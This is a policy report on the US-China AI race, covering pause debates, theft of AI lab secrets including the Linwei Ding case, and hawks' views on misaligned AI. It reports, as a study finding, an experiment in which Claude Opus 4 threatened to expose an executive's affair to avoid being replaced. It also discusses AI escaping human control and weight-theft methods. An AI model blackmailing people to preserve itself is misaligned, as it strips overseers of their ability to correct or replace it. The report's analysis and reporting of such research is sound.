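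The first premise is therefore sound if it means that Chinese developers are months behind, but it is much less certain that they could take the lead. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Chinese developers have stayed closer than those figures suggest partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says this is how its Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). *America First* argues that if Chinese labs depend on American models for their progress, an American slowdown might slow them too. In the formula, both *a′* and *w′* would then be lower than hawks assume. But Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies,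 and nobody has shown how much they depend on distillation. Their own research might also speed up if they had no American model to copy.

### Whether China would slow down

China already regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard directs them to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is supposed to refuse. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

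China's rules are good evidence that developers can progress quickly while obeying requirements to test models before release, but they don't show that China would accept a pause. Much of the testing concerns political content, and the 2023 rules exempt models that aren't offered to the public. A Chinese lab can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without the required testing.

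Beijing compared Amodei's essay calling for an AI slowdown to a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. The reaction shows that China dislikes a slowdown combined with tighter controls, but not how it would respond to a more equal offer.

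### What rules cost in speed

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of the main American safety bills, which mostly require companies to test for catastrophic abilities, publish safety policies and protect whistleblowers. He guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, while training a single future model could cost at least $25 billion. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs, and he allowed another 1 percent for later rules. With that 2 percent reduction, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would be about 9.8 times its size.

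Alexander says large chip exports, by contrast, could cut that tenfold advantage to about twofold. Supporting those exports is therefore hard to reconcile with opposing a testing rule because of China, though hawks who oppose both are consistent.

His estimate is a better measure of money than of time. If a rule delayed every American release by a month, the delay would use up about a third of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured. The loss would be smaller if the company kept training its next model during the tests, but a rule that stopped training would have a larger effect.

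SB 53 has not visibly helped China catch up since it took effect in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that China has trailed America by an average of four months since then, slightly longer than the three months it estimated earlier. But the law requires too little to show what a stricter one would do.

Alexander adds that some safety rules could help the United States compete. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and location checks on chips, which could help verify a pause, would also make smuggling harder. He accepts that laws on the everyday use of AI could be more burdensome, citing Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which would require schools, hospitals and small firms to carry out yearly assessments.

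### What voters say

Polls usually find that Americans prefer safety to speed. In a 2024 survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording helped produce that result by describing the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries.

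A 2025 Gallup survey is harder to dismiss because Gallup conducted it with Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. It found that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But Gallup asked the question without mentioning that China might take the lead, and voters may never have weighed that risk. The polls are better evidence that politicians can support safety rules without losing voters than that voters have rejected the hawks' reasoning.

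### What a Chinese lead would mean

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. In his essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model does not by itself produce military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, logistics and allies.

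*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what the United States would do with a victory. If it reached AGI a year or two before China and then let China catch up, it would have taken the risks of a race to gain only a temporary advantage. A hawk can answer that a year might be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. But loss of control also seems most likely in that case, so the assumption raises both *C* and *a*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who find second place unacceptable could come to tolerate a more than 10 percent chance of losing control.

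### A joint pause, bought time and talks

Many of the best-known supporters of a pause do not want the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the most famous of them, as asking for an agreement among enough major powers to leave no country at a disadvantage. David Krueger, who spoke at a recent protest for a pause, proposed that companies, and then the American and Chinese governments, each commit to pausing if the others do. The "China will win" argument has little force against these proposals, because both countries would stop, and is better directed at whether the proposals are feasible.

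AI Impacts asks what really prevents a few company leaders and the leader of China from reaching such an agreement. One obstacle is verification, because inspectors would have to find every large training run, and cheaper training makes the runs easier to hide. China would also need a reason to sign. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle China's progress in order to get a mutual deal. The threat would work only if the United States were willing to give something up in return, which is difficult for hawks who want the largest possible lead.

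Others would use the lead to make time for caution. Amodei claimed that chip controls and related measures could widen it significantly over three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the lead to gain time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. In the formula, a longer lead reduces *w′* and makes a pause less harmful. But Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Global Times, said that seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back is contradictory. He has a point, although the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while each tried to outdo the other.

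American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping that promise. It required little of either, and a limit on training AI would be a far bigger concession.

Some China hawks have rejected the conclusion that America must race without limits. Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, 2026). In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had called for faster development and strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025). By the following year Amodei still supported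 the controls but had changed his mind about faster development. Schmidt and Wang also warned in March 2025 against a government crash programme to build superintelligence, partly because China might sabotage it.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, made the same distinction in written testimony to the House China committee (Beall, 2025). He urged the government to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers in days, not months or years, and to supply American technology to allies before they had to turn to China's. But he said that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived", and that the United States should be open to a narrow deal with Beijing if it could verify compliance.

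## Theft from AI labs: prosecutions and security rules, 2018 to 2026

An American lead of a few months gives the United States little advantage if China can copy what American labs make, so hawks and safety advocates both want labs to be harder to steal from. Officials often blame the Chinese government for the thefts, but in AI cases prosecutors have struggled to prove its involvement in court.

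### What a thief can take

Stealing a finished model means copying its weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about 27 minutes. If the lab limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, long enough that someone might notice. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, and Meta could not get the copies back.

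A lab's methods for building models are much harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is held in source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. If better algorithms account for most of the recent progress, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argues, these methods may be worth more to a rival than the weights of one model, which other models will overtake within months. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that executives had not told the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual.

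China has few factories able to make advanced chips, so a stolen chip design is of limited use there. Knowing how to link thousands of chips into one machine is useful sooner, because it helps even a company that has only weaker or smuggled chips. Rivals can also train their own models on another model's answers, a method called distillation, without breaking in.

### RAND's five security levels

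*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, sets out how to protect weights and identifies 38 ways to steal them. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises these methods in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen password. Thieves can also enter a building, tamper with equipment before the lab receives it, or bribe or threaten staff.

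The RAND team estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop a stronger class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
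| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

Good commercial practice is enough for the lowest levels. Higher levels require a lab to keep the weights on a few closely monitored machines, give fewer people access to them, and watch its own employees. Nevo and colleagues thought labs would need help from national-security agencies to reach SL5. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers, so even that level offers no guarantee.

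Labs have reported much weaker protection. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put in place more than 100 security controls against criminals and other non-state attackers, roughly equivalent to SL3. It did not claim to stop sophisticated state attackers. Shortly before, it had dropped a requirement to protect the weights from employees with access to the systems that process them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's dangerous abilities, but a recommendation doesn't show what level the company meets. RAND researchers wrote in 2026 only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting algorithms.

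### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its AI data centres. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that was looking for a chief technology officer. That month he began moving Google's files out of the company.

According to The Wire China, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to his personal Google account. Copying this way removed authors' names and folder locations, which Google's monitoring software used to spot confidential material.

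By April 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the subjects: Google's AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The secrets concerned the machines that train models and did not include any model's weights.

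Ding accepted an offer of about $14,000 a month from Rongshu but left the start-up in April 2023. That October, while still employed by Google, he incorporated his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, invested in it for a 7 percent stake. Prosecutors said Ding had got into the incubator with a reference from a fake email account in the name of a Google vice president. In November he told investors that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He also courted state-owned companies and applied to a Shanghai government talent programme, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

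Google noticed some of the uploads in early December. Ding was in China when an investigator questioned him, and an intern had been swiping his badge to make it look as if he was in the office. The investigator closed the matter after Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Ding then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google suspended his access only after someone outside the company reported his pitch to investors. The FBI searched his house on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

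Ding stole carelessly and advertised what he could do, but Google still failed to detect him for 19 months. In its security levels, RAND assumes that a lab at SL3 can stop an insider, so the case is a reason to test labs' claims before believing them.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count, and economic espionage up to 15. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

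In 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage charges, ruling that prosecutors don't have to prove that the Chinese government ordered or sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. But he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. His lawyers had argued that he was keeping notes for his career and that the documents were not valuable secrets. Prosecutors had offered no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone. The FBI still called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), published by FDD, a hawkish think tank, described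 theft "on behalf of the Chinese government".

Chhabria disagreed, and on August 20 he acquitted Ding of economic espionage but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The problem was that Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September onwards. Prosecutors pointed to the download in December, but they had not argued at trial that it was a separate theft. Chhabria wrote that by autumn 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties.

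On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000.

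Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The government can appeal this acquittal because a win would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

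In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected to MiraclePlus, without waiting for the appeals. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law against foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

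This law lets officials act without a trial and without showing any benefit to the Chinese government. Hawks can therefore use it to avoid the problem that defeated the espionage charges, but the accused have less protection. Prosecutors had portrayed MiraclePlus as one of the parties Ding deceived, which fits awkwardly with punishing it for supporting the theft. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said that Chinese achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

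### Spies, profiteers and unproved charges

Prosecutors have proved that Beijing directed a theft only in cases outside AI. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine secrets from American companies. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. In another case, Xu Jiaqiang admitted stealing a former employer's source code to benefit a Chinese health agency, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*. His plea established that he meant to help the government, but not that the government had directed him.

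Thefts of AI technology for private gain are better documented. In July 2018 agents arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, as he prepared to fly to China. He had told Apple he was going to work for a Chinese electric-car company. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Prosecutors charged two more former Apple engineers with taking self-driving technology. One of them, Weibao Wang, had left for China years before prosecutors announced the charges against him in 2023.

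Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory-chip maker, went to trial over secrets belonging to the American company Micron. In 2024 a judge cleared it of economic espionage and the other charges, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. State backing made the accusation plausible, but prosecutors failed to prove that the company took the secrets.

| Defendant | Technology | Link to the Chinese government | Outcome |
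|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun | Jet engines | Proved: an intelligence officer | 20 years, 2022 |
| Xu Jiaqiang | Source code | Admitted intent to benefit a state agency | 5 years, 2018 |
| Fujian Jinhua | Memory chips | Alleged, not proved | Acquittal, 2024 |
| Xiaolang Zhang | Self-driving cars | No espionage charge | 120 days, 2024 |
| Linwei Ding | AI supercomputers | Alleged; judge found too little evidence | One year less a day, 2026; appeals pending |

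Sentences depend on more than the number of convictions. Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to one count of stealing missile-detection secrets and received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, the Justice Department announced. His prison term was nearly four times as long as Ding's for seven counts, but Gong had taken military technology.

The newest case has not reached trial. On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). In November, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the recorder was a way to steal knowledge that no limit on outgoing data would protect.

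American companies also accuse people recruited by their domestic rivals of theft. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken its secrets before a planned move to OpenAI.

These cases can't show how much Chinese intelligence steals from AI labs. Skilled spies are less likely to end up in court than engineers who boast to investors, and governments may keep the spying they discover secret. Hawks can reasonably want protection against state theft even without a conviction, but their argument then rests on China's abilities and its record in other industries, and the Ding case adds little to it.

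### Rules for lab security

In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The sponsors included John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat. The bill would require the National Security Agency to write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The agency would identify what most needed protection and which defenses required government help. It would also study how the government might build AI in a highly secure government facility, with vetted staff and controls against insider threats.

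Congress required similar guidance in the defense law for fiscal year 2026. The law also requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering theft and insider threats. Neither measure binds every lab, because the guidance is voluntary and a company can avoid the Pentagon's rules by not selling to it. California's SB 53 requires disclosure but sets no minimum level of security. The rescinded Diffusion Rule dealt more with deliberate transfers of model weights than with theft.

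The best argument for a binding rule is that a lab pays for all of its security but suffers only part of the damage from a theft. The rest falls on the country, so even a well-run company will probably spend too little. The drawback for hawks is that researchers work more slowly when they need permission to access model weights or can't discuss their methods with colleagues.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that start-ups could not protect superintelligence and that the government would have to take charge of building it. Government agencies have experience vetting staff, securing buildings and countering foreign spies. They have also suffered serious leaks, and moving the best researchers into one project would give those spies an obvious target.

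Safety advocates support most measures against theft short of a government takeover, because the developer's safeguards no longer apply to stolen weights and theft would erase the lead that gives developers time for testing.

Many of them disagree with the hawks about secrecy. Outside evaluators need access to a model to find its dangers, but each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Labs can reduce that risk by vetting evaluators and having them work on company premises. A classified government project would be harder to check. Employees might risk prosecution for warning the public, and a few officials could control the most powerful AI in the country. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, gives this concentration of power as a major reason not to centralise development.

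### The China Initiative and Chinese-born scientists

Staff vetting is especially sensitive because American AI depends on people from China. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and 37 percent had earned theirs in the United States. Rules that treated a Chinese background as a warning sign would put a large part of the workforce under suspicion.

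Attorney General Jeff Sessions began the Justice Department's China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors also used it against university scientists, often for failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

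Some of the academic cases failed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his connection to a Chinese university while he worked on NASA-funded research. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him on all charges, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reported. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. They convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his Chinese ties, but he had not stolen technology. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen.

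The Biden administration ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the Justice Department's national security division, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted from racial bias, but concluded that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful impression of prejudice.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to answer.

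Scientists became more anxious, and more of them left. Stanford researchers found that the number of Chinese-born scientists leaving the United States rose 75 percent after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic, anti-Asian hostility and better opportunities in China probably explain part of the increase. But even a modest effect from the initiative should trouble hawks, because a scientist who moves to China legally takes years of knowledge there.

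Supporters of a revival reply that the threat did not end with the programme. They cite Christopher Wray, who said in 2020, as FBI director, that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case "about every 10 hours", as California Insider recalled. That figure covers investigations, not proven thefts. They can also argue that the failed cases justify choosing better targets, and that a dedicated programme gives prosecutors the expertise and money for complicated investigations. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a successor called the CCP Initiative, but the Senate did not pass it.

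The government has kept prosecuting thefts without the old programme. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop adversaries from illegally obtaining sensitive technology (Adams and Brown, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, 2026). Olsen cited its work when he announced the charges against Ding. A revived initiative might bring more cases, but the main weakness in the case against Ding was the evidence of his intent, which a new programme would not have supplied. Google could have caught him earlier by checking why his badge was in California while his laptop was in China. Screening employees by birthplace would have cast suspicion on many colleagues who took nothing.

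## Misaligned AI as a threat or a weapon: the hawks' answers, 2024 to 2026

Better security can stop a model from being stolen, but it does nothing about a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Some hawks see advanced AI as a weapon that the United States must get first. Others think it is dangerous mainly in an enemy's hands. A smaller number think it is dangerous whoever builds it.

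These beliefs lead to different policies. A government that wants to get the weapon first should spend money and remove obstacles. If the danger is Chinese ownership, chip controls and lab security deal with most of it. But if any builder could lose control, the government also has to test American models, and it may need an agreement with Beijing. Many hawks hold more than one of these beliefs, so the policies they support depend on which belief they act on when the beliefs conflict.

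### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that the commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people at every kind of mental work and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

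The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before others. But Martina and Tong (2024) report in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment plan. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

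The recommendation treated AGI as a weapon to obtain first. It covered money and supplies but not how to check that the finished system would obey its owners. The comparison with the Manhattan Project leaves out the problem that worries safety advocates most, which is that an AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, could make its own plans and disobey its owners.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a fuller case for a government project five months earlier in *Situational Awareness*. According to Lawfare, he expected AGI as soon as 2027, thought "the free world's very survival" depended on the outcome, and was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) recounts his prediction that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. No prosecution has shown that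 this happened, though successful spying might stay secret.

Aschenbrenner also took misalignment seriously. According to the chapter summaries in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he called controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved problem and warned that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He hoped that a large American lead would leave time to solve it. His argument therefore draws on all three beliefs, and it works best if the lead is large. If China is only months behind, it gives the government a reason to hurry through the stage he considered most dangerous.

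### Loss of control reaches Congress

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND described AGI to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee as several dangers at once. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the world's best programmers. His five problems were:

- a sudden breakthrough that gives one country a decisive weapon;
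- a broader shift in economic and military power towards the countries that use AGI best;
- people without expertise becoming able to make weapons of mass destruction;
- AI systems that act on their own and escape human control;
- instability between countries while they compete to build AGI.

Only the fourth is misalignment, but the fifth also gives hawks a reason for caution, because fear of losing the race could start a war before anyone builds AGI. A later collection of papers, RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), considers whether the uncertain period before AGI might be more dangerous than the rapid change around its arrival.

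The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI on June 25, 2025. The transcript in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) contains clear examples of all three beliefs.

| Speaker | Main belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchie Torres, Democrat | A weapon to obtain first | The first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century |
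| Zach Nunn, Republican | A weapon to obtain first | AI is "the Manhattan Project of our generation" |
| John Moolenaar, Republican chairman | Dangerous in China's hands | The world faces a choice between "freedom or digital tyranny" |
| Thomas Mahnken, defense analyst | Dangerous in China's hands | America could lose by slowing down out of fear, or by letting China take its innovations |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, senior Democrat | Dangerous whoever builds it | Nobody should release American or Chinese AI before knowing it is safe |
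| Jill Tokuda, Democrat | Dangerous whoever builds it | Any country, including the United States, might lose control of its AI |
| Mark Beall, former Pentagon official | Dangerous whoever builds it | The race to superintelligence is "humanity against time" |

Four of the 16 members present raised loss of control: Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and two Republicans, Neal Dunn and Nathaniel Moran. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight an army of machines, and said he was working on a bill requiring AGI to follow human values and laws. Tokuda asked whether a loss of control anywhere could create an independent AI that every country would have to contend with. She had run out of time, so she requested written answers.

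Dunn asked about an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave the model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Dunn not to worry, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt much better.

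*Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) had called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because developers also had to get safety right. Yet at the hearing Clark said of the blackmail experiment, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He had a point about openness, since Americans might never hear of a similar failure in a Chinese lab. But the model that tried blackmail was American, so the experiment was poor evidence that the danger lay mainly in China.

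Moran similarly used an argument about a danger that could come from any developer to set a limit for China. He asked about AI systems that do their own research and rewrite their own programming in ways people can't control, and about what line the United States must not let China cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors. Moran agreed, then repeated that America had to win the race.

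Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked whether putting safety first would slow America down. Clark compared safety to seat belts, which helped carmakers sell more cars. Mahnken said too much attention to safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. He did worry about China's reliance on AI, because Chinese commanders might trust an algorithm's plan too much and start a war they could not win.

The hearing encouraged safety advocates. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a LessWrong post, still found "way too much obsession" with beating China but called the hearing progress.

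That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The testers would assess the risks of losing control of a model and of an adversary turning it into a weapon. Beall had asked the House committee for a classified programme to measure the same two risks.

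Congress has not passed the bill. Hawley's sponsorship is weak evidence that hawks are changing their views, because although he is tough on China, his distrust of large technology companies would give him a reason to support testing even if China had no AI industry.

The defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025, is better evidence because the hawks' own committees wrote it. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The steering committee must study possible routes to AGI, rivals' progress towards it, and ways to keep the technology under human oversight, with a report due in January 2027. Congress thus treated loss of control as a risk worth studying, but the law does not require any developer to change a model.

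### Sabotage as a deterrent

The most detailed attempt to fit misalignment into a national-security strategy was *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argued that a race to superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one in the lead. The partnership was unusual because Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, while Wang's company, Scale AI, was a Pentagon contractor.

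Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument with AI that can do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They call this an "intelligence recursion" and think that losing control of one run at full speed would be "highly likely and the default".

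If a country begins such a project and loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it might invent weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear forces, for instance by finding their submarines or shooting down their missiles. A rival would be in danger either way and less able to respond the longer it waited, so it would have a strong reason to wreck the project before completion.

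The rival would also have many ways to sabotage the project. Spies could find out what the project was doing, and insiders or hackers could then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, or fire missiles at it. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it still wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal employees.

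A government that expects all this has little to gain from starting. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They believe that it already exists, because data centres are vulnerable, and that governments need only recognise it, without first negotiating a treaty.

They use the same reasoning against the commission's Manhattan Project. China could see a giant desert facility by satellite, and many of the best researchers in it would have to be Chinese citizens. Beijing would not wait for America to either dominate the world or lose control of its AI. They also don't think a voluntary pause would work, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid.

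Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent, and they contrast this with the original Manhattan Project. Its scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, would accept a risk of no more than about three in a million.

A rival can't easily see what happens inside a data centre, so it has to estimate the chance, *q*, that the data centre is part of a bid for dominance. Let *L* be the loss the rival expects if it lets such a bid continue, and *E* what it expects to lose by sabotaging the data centre, including through retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if *qL* is greater than *E*.

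If *L* is 50 times *E*, a chance of just over 2 percent that a project is dangerous is enough to justify sabotage, so a frightened government would have reason to attack many harmless data centres. If *E* is as large as *L*, sabotage is never worthwhile and the threat deters nobody. The plan works best between these extremes, when the rival can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

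Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying is easy, because at most companies one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. They also think the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections, which would lower *q* for ordinary data centres. In time, AI inspectors might check a site and report only whether it was obeying the rules, without revealing its secrets.

Those answers are reasonable as long as a dangerous project needs an enormous data centre, but weaker if more efficient training makes a smaller one sufficient. The mistaken belief in a missile gap led the United States to overspend, but a similar mistake under MAIM could lead to an attack.

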